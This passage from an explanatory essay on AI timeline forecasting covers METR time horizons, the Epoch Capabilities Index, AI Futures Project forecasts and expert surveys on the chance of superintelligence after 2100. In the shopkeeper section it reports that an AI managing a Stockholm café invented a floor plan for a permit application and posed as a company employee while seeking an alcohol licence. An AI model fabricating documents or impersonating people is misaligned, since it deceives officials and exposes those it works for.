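A 16-hour horizon is less impressive than it sounds, because METR's professionals are new to the code they work on. Wiblin thinks someone who knew the code well could sometimes finish in a tenth of the time. If so, the horizon against experienced staff might be less than two hours. That would delay the forecast date by only 13 months if the horizon doubles every four months, or by about two years if it doubles every seven.

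Success half the time is also a low standard. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of roughly that length, it always completed about a third, never completed another third, and sometimes completed the rest. Giving the AI more attempts helps with the tasks it sometimes completes, but a company can't lay off its programmers if the AI never manages a third of their work. METR also publishes horizons for 80% reliability, which are shorter but have grown at a similar rate. It doesn't publish them for 99% because it would need far more tasks to measure them accurately.

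The most serious limit is that METR's tasks have clear instructions and results that a computer can mark. AI does worse on messier tasks, and worse still when METR judges the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to other kinds of work, including driving and operating a computer, and found similar exponential growth but very different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

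Suppose AI's horizon for some messy kind of work is a thousand times shorter than its horizon for programming. If the shorter horizon also doubles every seven months, it will reach today's programming horizon in about six years. So even a gap that large wouldn't cause a long delay by itself. For a long delay, the horizon for messy work would have to grow very slowly, and we can't tell from METR's programming figures whether it does.

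### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers a wider range of abilities. Epoch AI calculates it from 41 benchmarks, which are standard tests of skills such as mathematics, programming and general knowledge. A simple average of the scores wouldn't work, because older and newer models have often taken different tests, and a test no longer shows which models are better once they all get nearly full marks.

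Schools have the same problem when pupils sit different exams, and Epoch AI borrows a solution called item response theory. It estimates a capability *C* for each model and a difficulty *D* for each benchmark. A third number, α, describes how steeply scores on the benchmark rise with capability. The expected score is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If an old model has taken an easy and a medium test, and a new one has taken a medium and a hard test, the medium test links them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method and suggests using it to detect a sudden acceleration, such as automated AI research might cause.

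Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 on its scale and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November, above the trend for reasoning models before GPT-6 Astra. In August the AI Futures Project had put the leading models at 161, with growth of 15 points a year. By that reckoning, Fable 5.2 represents more than ten months of progress in about three. But a single record is a noisy measure, and the 161 was a setting in a forecasting model.

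*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ. A rise in IQ from 115 to 130 isn't necessarily the same gain in intelligence as a rise from 85 to 100, because the spacing depends on the statistician's assumptions, as it does for the index. Progress on both the index and METR's horizons seemed to accelerate in 2024, but according to the essay, flaws common to both measures might explain this.

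This is a good reason to be careful with statements such as "progress has doubled". It is a much weaker reason to doubt that models are improving, since newer models do pass harder tests. A bigger problem for forecasting is that no point on the index marks superintelligence. Even if scores rise by a steady 15 points a year, forecasters can't turn that trend into a date until somebody specifies what a model scoring, say, 250 could do.

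### How long can the inputs keep growing?

In a January talk, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, Wiblin (2026) says that AI companies can't keep taking a larger share of the world's chips, electricity and technical staff forever. He calls 2028 to 2032 a make-or-break period. By 2032 the next large model might cost $1 trillion or even $10 trillion to train, and investors may refuse to pay for it unless AI has begun replacing human labour on a massive scale.

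Customers have been keen to pay so far. The price of renting an H100, by now an old chip, rose by half between December 2025 and July 2026, even though the world's supply of AI computing was tripling each year. In January, Wiblin worried that models were improving mainly because companies let them think for longer, which costs more money for every question. He partly withdrew this concern in July because Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had found that AI still completed METR's tasks for about 3% of what a person would cost.

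Wiblin says that if AGI didn't arrive within the window, people would almost certainly still develop it, through "a bit of a slower grind" as companies built more chip factories and improved each chip. A shortage of inputs after 2032 is therefore a good reason to move a forecast from 2030 to 2040 or 2050, but moving it to 2100 would require some other barrier as well.

### From trends to dates

The AI Futures Project, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has the best-known model for turning these trends into dates. It forecasts when AI will reach several milestones, including:

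- **Automated Coder**: an AI so good that the leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher**: an AI that the company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI**: an AI that is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The last of these is close to what Chalmers called AI+, so even it falls well short of superintelligence in his sense.

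The model projects effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms. As effective compute grows, AI does more of the coding and gets better at choosing experiments, a skill the forecasters call research taste, and this makes effective compute grow faster. The forecasters also need to know how much effective compute an Automated Coder would require. They originally estimated this from METR's time horizons, but nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) therefore added two other methods.

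Their favourite method uses "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. In the simplest version, Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the part above 1 doubled every five months, and that uplift would reach 20 with an Automated Coder. The part above 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings. At five months each, that is 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

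The starting figure is very uncertain. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4, which is probably too high. With the same doubling time, the projected date is spring 2030 if uplift starts at 1.04 and autumn 2027 if it starts at 4. If uplift keeps growing exponentially, disagreement about how useful AI is today therefore changes the date by less than three years.

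The other new method uses revenue. The AI Futures Project found that the leading company's revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI, and guessed how much that company would earn by the time it had an Automated Coder. Short revenue trends can be badly misleading. Wiblin calculated that if Anthropic's revenue kept growing as it did in the first half of 2026, it would equal the output of the world economy in early 2028. The AI Futures Project assumes much slower growth.

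Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date. The methods aren't fully independent, because he chose the numbers for each, and the forecasters admit they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views. Their August forecasts for an Automated Coder assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
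|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three medians lie within about two years of each other, but the dates in the last column are up to 40 years apart. Lifland allowed for unknown mistakes in the model and for a shortage of training data. Halstead thought the model's nearly 90% chance of an Automated Coder by 2035 was overconfident and lowered it to 80%. Measurements support fairly precise near-term forecasts if the trends continue, but estimates of how long to wait if they don't rest mostly on judgement.

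Progress beyond an Automated Coder might also be slow. Halstead limited the time from there to Top-Expert-Dominating AI to two years in some simulations, five in others and ten in others, and set no limit in the rest. He also set a minimum of six months in a quarter of the simulations, in case some part of the research can't be hurried.

### The revisions of autumn 2026

In November, many forecasters brought their dates forward because METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows the work down. They put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35–65%.

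They calculated from METR's figures that AI's help alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. Among the simulations that matched the new figure, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. That date moved later when they also required the speedup in May to have been only 1.2 times. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

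These forecasts change a lot. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the August update moved it to November 2027. According to Wiblin, an earlier correction added one to two years because the forecasters had left out the tendency of AI research to get harder.

Their record is still fairly good. Kokotajlo and others published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, and *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared it with what happened. Progress on quantitative measures had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised to about 75%. At 75% of the pace, four years of predicted progress would take only a little over five years.

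The November update depends heavily on one redacted report about one company. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that OpenAI published richer data on a similar measure later that month and found only a small increase in its own rate of progress, even though many of its employees used AI worth tens of thousands of dollars a day. Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 slightly below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. But he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, again assuming no slowdown.

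OpenAI's result is a good reason to doubt a 2027 date, but showing that AI research won't be largely automated by 2060 would take much stronger evidence.

### AI as a shopkeeper

Wiblin thinks AI's weakness at messy work is the strongest argument against expecting AGI soon. His July review covers several tests, starting with those most like an exam and ending with those most like a job.

OpenAI's GDPval consists of separate, well-defined tasks from 44 professions. In September 2025, human graders preferred the best models' work to a professional's about 40% of the time. By July 2026, graders preferred the professional's work to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time, although these graders were AI systems.

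Running a whole business is harder for AI models. In the simulation Vending-Bench 2, a model starts with $500 and a vending machine and has to make as much money as it can. Over about a year, the final balances of successive leading models rose from around $1,000 to around $10,000. The designers think a good human player could make more than $60,000. The models rarely look for the most profitable strategy, which in this game involves negotiating suppliers' prices down to almost nothing and selling only expensive items.

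Andon Labs, a company that tests AI in real businesses, had one AI manage a café in Stockholm and another manage a shop in San Francisco. The café's manager, Mona, hired two baristas and found an electricity supplier. But it invented a floor plan for its outdoor seating application, and posed as an Andon Labs employee while trying to get an alcohol licence. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months, while the shop's fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three. Most new cafés fail under human managers too, so the losses are weaker evidence of bad management than the strange decisions are.

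The best model succeeded on 3% of the long office projects in a test called AA-Briefcase, partly because the marking is strict. If a project had 20 independent requirements and a model met each one 84% of the time, it would fully succeed on about 3% of projects. A model can therefore do much of the work competently and still score low, though a client may still reject a report with three serious errors.

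Wiblin says AI has gone "from catastrophic failure to mere failure" at such work. No test yet shows whether AI is improving faster at this work or at programming, because nobody has a common scale for the two. Ramez Naam, drawing on data from inside OpenAI and Google, thinks the gap between forecasts and real work is widening. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he says test designers tend to choose clear-cut tasks because a computer has to mark the answers. He still calls AI's real-world abilities impressive, and he mainly disputes the forecast that AI will complete years-long tasks by 2027.

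Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan make a similar point in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describing a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that a computer can check and on open-ended ones. They still expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly. The gap can grow while AI improves at both kinds of task. If AI became a hundred times better at mathematics and only three times better at management, the gap would be much wider, but AI would still be better at management than before. Anyone who argues from this gap to a delay past 2100 would have to show that progress on open-ended work will nearly stop.

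### What the doubters disagree about

Wiblin traces most of the disagreement within the AI industry to four open questions.

- **How many skills does AI need before it can improve itself without people?** Good coding clearly isn't enough. AI might need the insight of a star researcher, or it might manage with ordinary insight if there were enough fast copies.
- **Are crucial abilities missing?** Models may still lack original insight, or the ability to learn from a few examples in unfamiliar situations.
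- **Does training on checkable tasks improve other skills?** If it does, more of the same training might be enough to reach human level at everything. If it doesn't, AI could become a superhuman programmer that still can't run a small business.
- **Would automating AI research make much difference?** If experiments still had to wait for chips, replacing every researcher with AI might only double the pace. It might also multiply it by twenty.

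Pessimistic answers to all four questions would rule out superintelligence in 2028. But according to Wiblin, even the people in the industry with the longest timelines expect it within about 25 years, and he said that "long timelines" had become ridiculously short. In July, he thought fully automated AI research was plausible in 2028, with a real chance of a slower path lasting until the mid-2030s.

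The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *Broad timelines* that the evidence isn't good enough to pick out a narrow range of dates, so people should spread their probability widely and plan for both early and late arrival. Lifland's August forecast is an example, with an even chance of an Automated Coder by 2030 and a 10% chance of waiting until after 2070. Ord's approach leaves more room for a very late date than Wiblin's does, but it is also a reason not to be confident in any date, including one after 2100.

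Other sceptics are talking mainly about the present. Melanie Mitchell told CBS News in September that today's systems are nowhere near matching the general capabilities of humans. Somebody could agree with her and still expect superintelligence in 2070, since the date also depends on how quickly the systems improve.

The delays implied by these doubts also can't simply be added together, because the doubts overlap. Poor results in the café, an inability to learn on the job and weak benefits from training on mathematics could all have the same cause, and one discovery might remove it. Even the industry's slowest forecasters allow only 25 years, a figure that would have to triple to put superintelligence past 2100. Errors that large are possible in this field, as Good's missed date shows. But Good was writing when no computer could hold a conversation, and today's forecasters can at least measure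 how quickly the machines are improving.

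## How much probability do forecasters give to arrival after 2100?

Most forecasters who have recently given an estimate see about a one in five chance that human-level AI will arrive after 2100 or never. Other questions and methods have produced estimates of one in two, or even four in five. Hardly anyone has asked forecasters about superintelligence, which may arrive much later than human-level AI.

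### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts sent a survey to everyone it could reach who had published at one of six leading AI venues the year before. About 15%, or 2,778 people, replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports their answers.

Of these, 1,714 estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and another 774 estimated the same for every *occupation*. Both estimates concerned feasibility, not adoption by employers. AI Impacts had asked nearly the same questions in 2022, and in 2016, when 352 researchers took part, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017).

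| Year of survey | Even chance of machines doing every task | Even chance of machines doing every job |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, also ran one in 2024. In October 2025 she wrote in *FAQ* that the results were "coming soon", but AI Impacts does not appear to have published them. In early 2026 *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* still treated the 2023 survey as the most recent large one.

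### Why the two dates are 69 years apart

In all three surveys, the forecast dates for machines being able to do every task and every job were more than sixty years apart. The dates ought to be similar, since jobs are made up of tasks and machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, or come very close. Grace and colleagues say they don't know why the gap is so large.

They mention two differences between the questions. Before estimating when all jobs would be automated, people had to give estimates for four particular jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and think of a job that would be among the last to go. Someone who has just pictured a surgeon at work may notice obstacles that the phrase "every task" doesn't bring to mind. Also, only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. This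 second difference probably explains only a little of the gap, since people would have to think a catastrophe extremely likely for it to move the date by 69 years.

The form of the question also affected the forecasts. Half the researchers gave a year for each of several probabilities, and the other half gave a probability for each of several years. When asked about tasks, those who gave years put the 50% mark at 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities put it at 34.

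These answers don't look like settled beliefs, since only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when such machines would arrive. That is a reason to distrust both the earlier date, for tasks, and the later one, for jobs. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) found that the result for tasks had received far more coverage than the result for jobs. It combined the two and got an even chance of arrival by 2073.

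### From a median to a chance of delay

A median date doesn't determine how much probability lies beyond 2100. The simplest way to estimate that probability is to assume the same chance of success every year. If the median wait is *m* years, the chance of waiting longer than *t* years is then 0.5^(*t*/*m*).

The end of 2100 was 77 years away in 2023. Assuming the chance of arrival is the same each year until it happens, a median of 2047, or a wait of 24 years, gives a chance of arrival after 2100 of 0.5^(77/24), or about 11%. A median of 2116, or a wait of 93 years, gives about 56%. The form of the question also affects the result, since a median wait of 17 years gives 4% and one of 34 years gives 21%.

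AI Impacts instead fitted a curve to each person's answers and then averaged the curves. According to Adamczewski, the average curve for tasks doesn't reach 80% until 2110, so it leaves slightly more than 20% of the probability after 2100, about twice what the simple formula gives. The curve for jobs leaves slightly more than half after 2100 and doesn't reach 80% until 2843.

The simple formula underestimates the probability of arrival after 2100 for tasks because it treats the researchers as if they all agreed. Suppose half of them think the median wait is 10 years and the other half think it is 80. Averaging their forecasts gives a 50% chance of arrival within 24 years, by 2047, but also a 26% chance of arrival after 2100. Nearly all of that 26% comes from the half who expect the longer wait.

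Researchers disagreed even more sharply about jobs. Adamczewski found that one large group thought full automation by 2100 almost certain and another large group thought it almost impossible, so very few held a view near the average of about 50%. In his combined forecast, the median researcher gave an 80% chance of automation by 2103, but a quarter of researchers gave 25% or less. In 2023, a substantial minority of AI researchers therefore expected a delay past 2100.

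### Adding the step to superintelligence

None of these dates is for superintelligence. AI Impacts' closest question, in its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), was how soon there would be machines "vastly better than humans at all professions", assuming that machines could already do every task. The median answers from 282 people were a 10% chance within two years and a 60% chance within thirty. This is a lower bar than Chalmers's, because a machine that was only vastly cheaper than people would also count.

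Combining this with the dates for tasks gives a rough forecast, assuming that the step from human-level AI to vastly better machines also has a constant yearly chance, equivalent to 60% within thirty years. With the simple 2047 median, vastly better machines have about a 33% chance of arriving after 2100, compared with 11% for human-level AI. With the two groups of researchers, one expecting a short wait and the other a long one, the chance is about 42%, compared with 26% for human-level AI.

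This calculation combines answers from different people. It also assumes that the step from human-level AI to superintelligence takes equally long whether human-level AI arrives early or late, and that people who were unsure the step would happen within thirty years would expect it eventually. But it suggests that the researchers surveyed in 2023, who are usually quoted as expecting human-level AI by 2047, would have given superintelligence a substantial chance of arriving after 2100.

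### Methods that give longer delays

Tom Davidson's report *Semi-Informative Priors over AI Timelines* (2021) is one of the most careful attempts to forecast human-level AI without judging how close existing systems are to it. Davidson treated each year of AI research since 1956 as an attempt that failed. After *n* failures, the chance of success in the next year is

1 ÷ (*m* + *n*)

where 1/*m* is the chance one would have given to success in the very first year. His main choice was 1/300, partly from looking at how often people achieve other ambitious goals, such as proving famous mathematical conjectures.

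By the end of 2020, 64 years had passed without success. Multiplying the chances of failure for each of the next 80 years gives (300 + 63) ÷ (300 + 143), or 82%, so there is an 18% chance of human-level AI by the end of 2100. Davidson's overall estimate was about 20%, because he also tried counting research effort and computing power instead of years. That leaves about an 80% chance that human-level AI arrives later or never.

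The result depends heavily on *m*. An *m* of 100 gives a 33% chance of arrival by 2100, and an *m* of 1,000 gives 7%. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for someone who starts out knowing nothing, sets *m* at 2 and gives 55%.

A bigger problem with using the method today is that it counts failures but not progress. Repeating the calculation at the end of 2026 raises the chance of delay from 82% to 83%, because human-level AI by Davidson's definition has still not arrived. The chance would rise again the next year even if AI proved every open conjecture in mathematics. Davidson meant his figure as a starting point, to be adjusted for other evidence. That made sense in 2021, but there is now so much other evidence that the starting point should count for little.

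Robin Hanson arrived at an even longer delay by asking AI researchers about their own specialities. In 2012 he reported asking about a dozen he had met how far their part of the field had come towards human ability in the past twenty years. They typically said 5–10%, and most hadn't noticed any acceleration. At that pace, the remaining 90–95% would take another 180 to 380 years.

In 2023, AI Impacts asked far more people a question similar to Hanson's. Grace and colleagues report that the median projection from these answers was 19 years. About 60% of researchers said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field, and only 17% said the first half. Hanson's respondents were mostly describing the years before the neural network boom. His method may still be reasonable, but anyone using it now should use the newer answers, which no longer imply a wait of centuries.

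Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors model, which compares the computing power needed to train AI with what nature has used, gave a median arrival date of about 2052 and a roughly 20% probability of arrival after 2100. Algorithms have improved much faster than she assumed, so the same model would now give a lower probability. Grace and colleagues also list a model based on brain emulation, with a median of 2064, and one based on the rate of new insights, with a median after the year 3000. These models all look reasonable, but their medians span more than nine centuries, so the forecast depends far more on the choice of model than on the calculations within it.

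Superforecasters, people with good records of forecasting world events, were also fairly cautious in 2022. One group, from the company Good Judgment, gave a 60% chance of AGI by 2100, which is close to Chalmers's "somewhere over one-half" in 2010. Another, in a tournament on existential risks, gave 75%. Both groups answered before the release of ChatGPT.

### Forecasts since ChatGPT

The best recent figure comes from Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which surveyed a panel of AI experts and superforecasters between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that AGI existed. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least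 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost.

The experts' median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which they gave an 80% probability. Without that assumption, the probability of arrival reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, because 62.5% of 80% is 50%. The experts' conditional probabilities were 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so interpolating gives a date of about 2057.

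The remaining 20% reflects technical difficulty, but also the chance that governments ban AGI, that a catastrophe stops its development, or that it arrives but the panel can't agree that it has. However, the definition leaves out physical work, which could take longer to automate.

People who forecast AI as a hobby or profession expect it sooner. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for the first general AI moved from 2055 in January 2022 to 2033 in June 2025, according to *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025). AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes a group of forecasters whose median for human-level AI was 2030. We can't infer much from either median about the chance of arrival after 2100. The simple formula would turn a median of 2033 into a chance of less than 1% that general AI arrives after 2100, but that would repeat the mistake of treating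 a divided group as if everyone in it agreed.

| Forecast of human-level AI | Date of forecast | Even chance by | Chance after 2100 or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's biological anchors | 2020 | about 2052 | about 20% |
| Davidson's priors | 2021 | after 2100 | about 80% |
| Good Judgment superforecasters | 2022 | 2070–2100 | 40% |
| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | 2081 | 25% |
| AI researchers, every task | 2023 | 2047 | just over 20% |
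| AI researchers, every job | 2023 | 2116 | just over 50% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | 2026 | about 2057 | 20% |

The rows use different definitions, so small differences between them mean little. Among the superforecasters, though, the median date has moved decades earlier since 2022, while the chance of a delay past 2100 has fallen only from 25–40% to about 20%.

### Too early, then too late

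The famous early forecasts, such as Good's for 2000 and Yudkowsky's 1996 forecast for 2021, were too optimistic. An older survey, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, reported a 90% chance of human-level machines by 2075. That left less than 10% for arrival after 2100, so experts haven't simply become more confident over time.

By contrast, forecasts made in the past few years have mostly underestimated AI progress. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts and concluded that nearly everyone had expected too little progress, though company leaders had expected slightly too much. Todd had predicted a score of 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September.

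Several other results fit this pattern. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, though the problems change over time. A commenter on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* complained that researchers in 2022 had thought several abilities were five years away, but ChatGPT showed them within months. Researchers in 2023 expected AI to write a bestselling novel twenty years before it could solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, but AI solved such problems within three years.

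The record has exceptions. Of 18 tasks that AI Impacts asked about in both 2016 and 2023, researchers moved their predictions later for 15. AI Futures Project found that forecasts for 2025 were about right on benchmarks and too low only on revenue. Metaculus forecasters changed direction during 2025. According to Wiblin, they moved their date for AGI from July 2031 to November 2033, just before AI agents became much more useful.

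Wiblin quotes Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who works for the US government, as writing in a personal capacity in March 2026 that the world was "around the 90th percentile" of his timelines from 2021. He presumably meant that AI had advanced faster than in about 90% of the futures he had imagined. He added that timelines of one to four years were consistent with existing trends, and that there was no longer strong quantitative evidence against transformative AI arriving soon.

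Christiano's experience is good evidence that he should have expected faster progress, but weaker evidence about whether progress will continue all the way to superintelligence. Someone who sees AI progress faster than they expected should also expect superintelligence sooner, unless they think something may stop progress before then.

### How much a surprise should change a forecast for 2100

The earlier example of two groups of researchers shows how a near-term surprise can move the median forecast without changing the probability of a late arrival. Suppose the optimists cut their median wait from 10 years to 3, while the pessimists keep theirs at 80. The combined median falls from 24 years to about 11, but the chance of arrival after 2100 stays at about 26%, because almost all of it comes from the pessimists.

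Whether recent progress should change the pessimists' minds depends on what they think will cause the delay. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance to a barrier that lasts past 2100. If the progress of the past three years was twice as likely without that barrier as with it, the chance should fall to about 11%, and if it was five times as likely, to about 5%. If the progress was equally likely either way, the chance should stay at 20%.

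The proofs of 2026 are strong evidence against the view that machines could never have deep mathematical insights, because they were far more than five times as likely if that view was wrong as if it was right. They are much weaker evidence against the view that AI will fail to learn messy work where nobody can check the answers, since someone who holds that view could have expected AI to advance quickly in mathematics. For someone who expects governments to ban superintelligence, fast progress might even make a long delay more likely.

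People's success at predicting the next year of AI progress is also surprisingly weak evidence of whose long-term view is right. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared forecasters who expected human-level AI by 2030 with those who expected it later. The two groups did about equally well, and the later group's small advantage was not statistically significant. Some forecasters disagreed less about how fast benchmark scores would rise than about whether higher scores would soon lead to AI that could transform the economy.

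The Forecasting Research Institute's panel answered before OpenAI's October proofs and METR's report on Anthropic, so its members would probably give earlier dates now. They would also have reason to lower the 20%, though perhaps not by much, since it covers bans and disasters as well as technical barriers.
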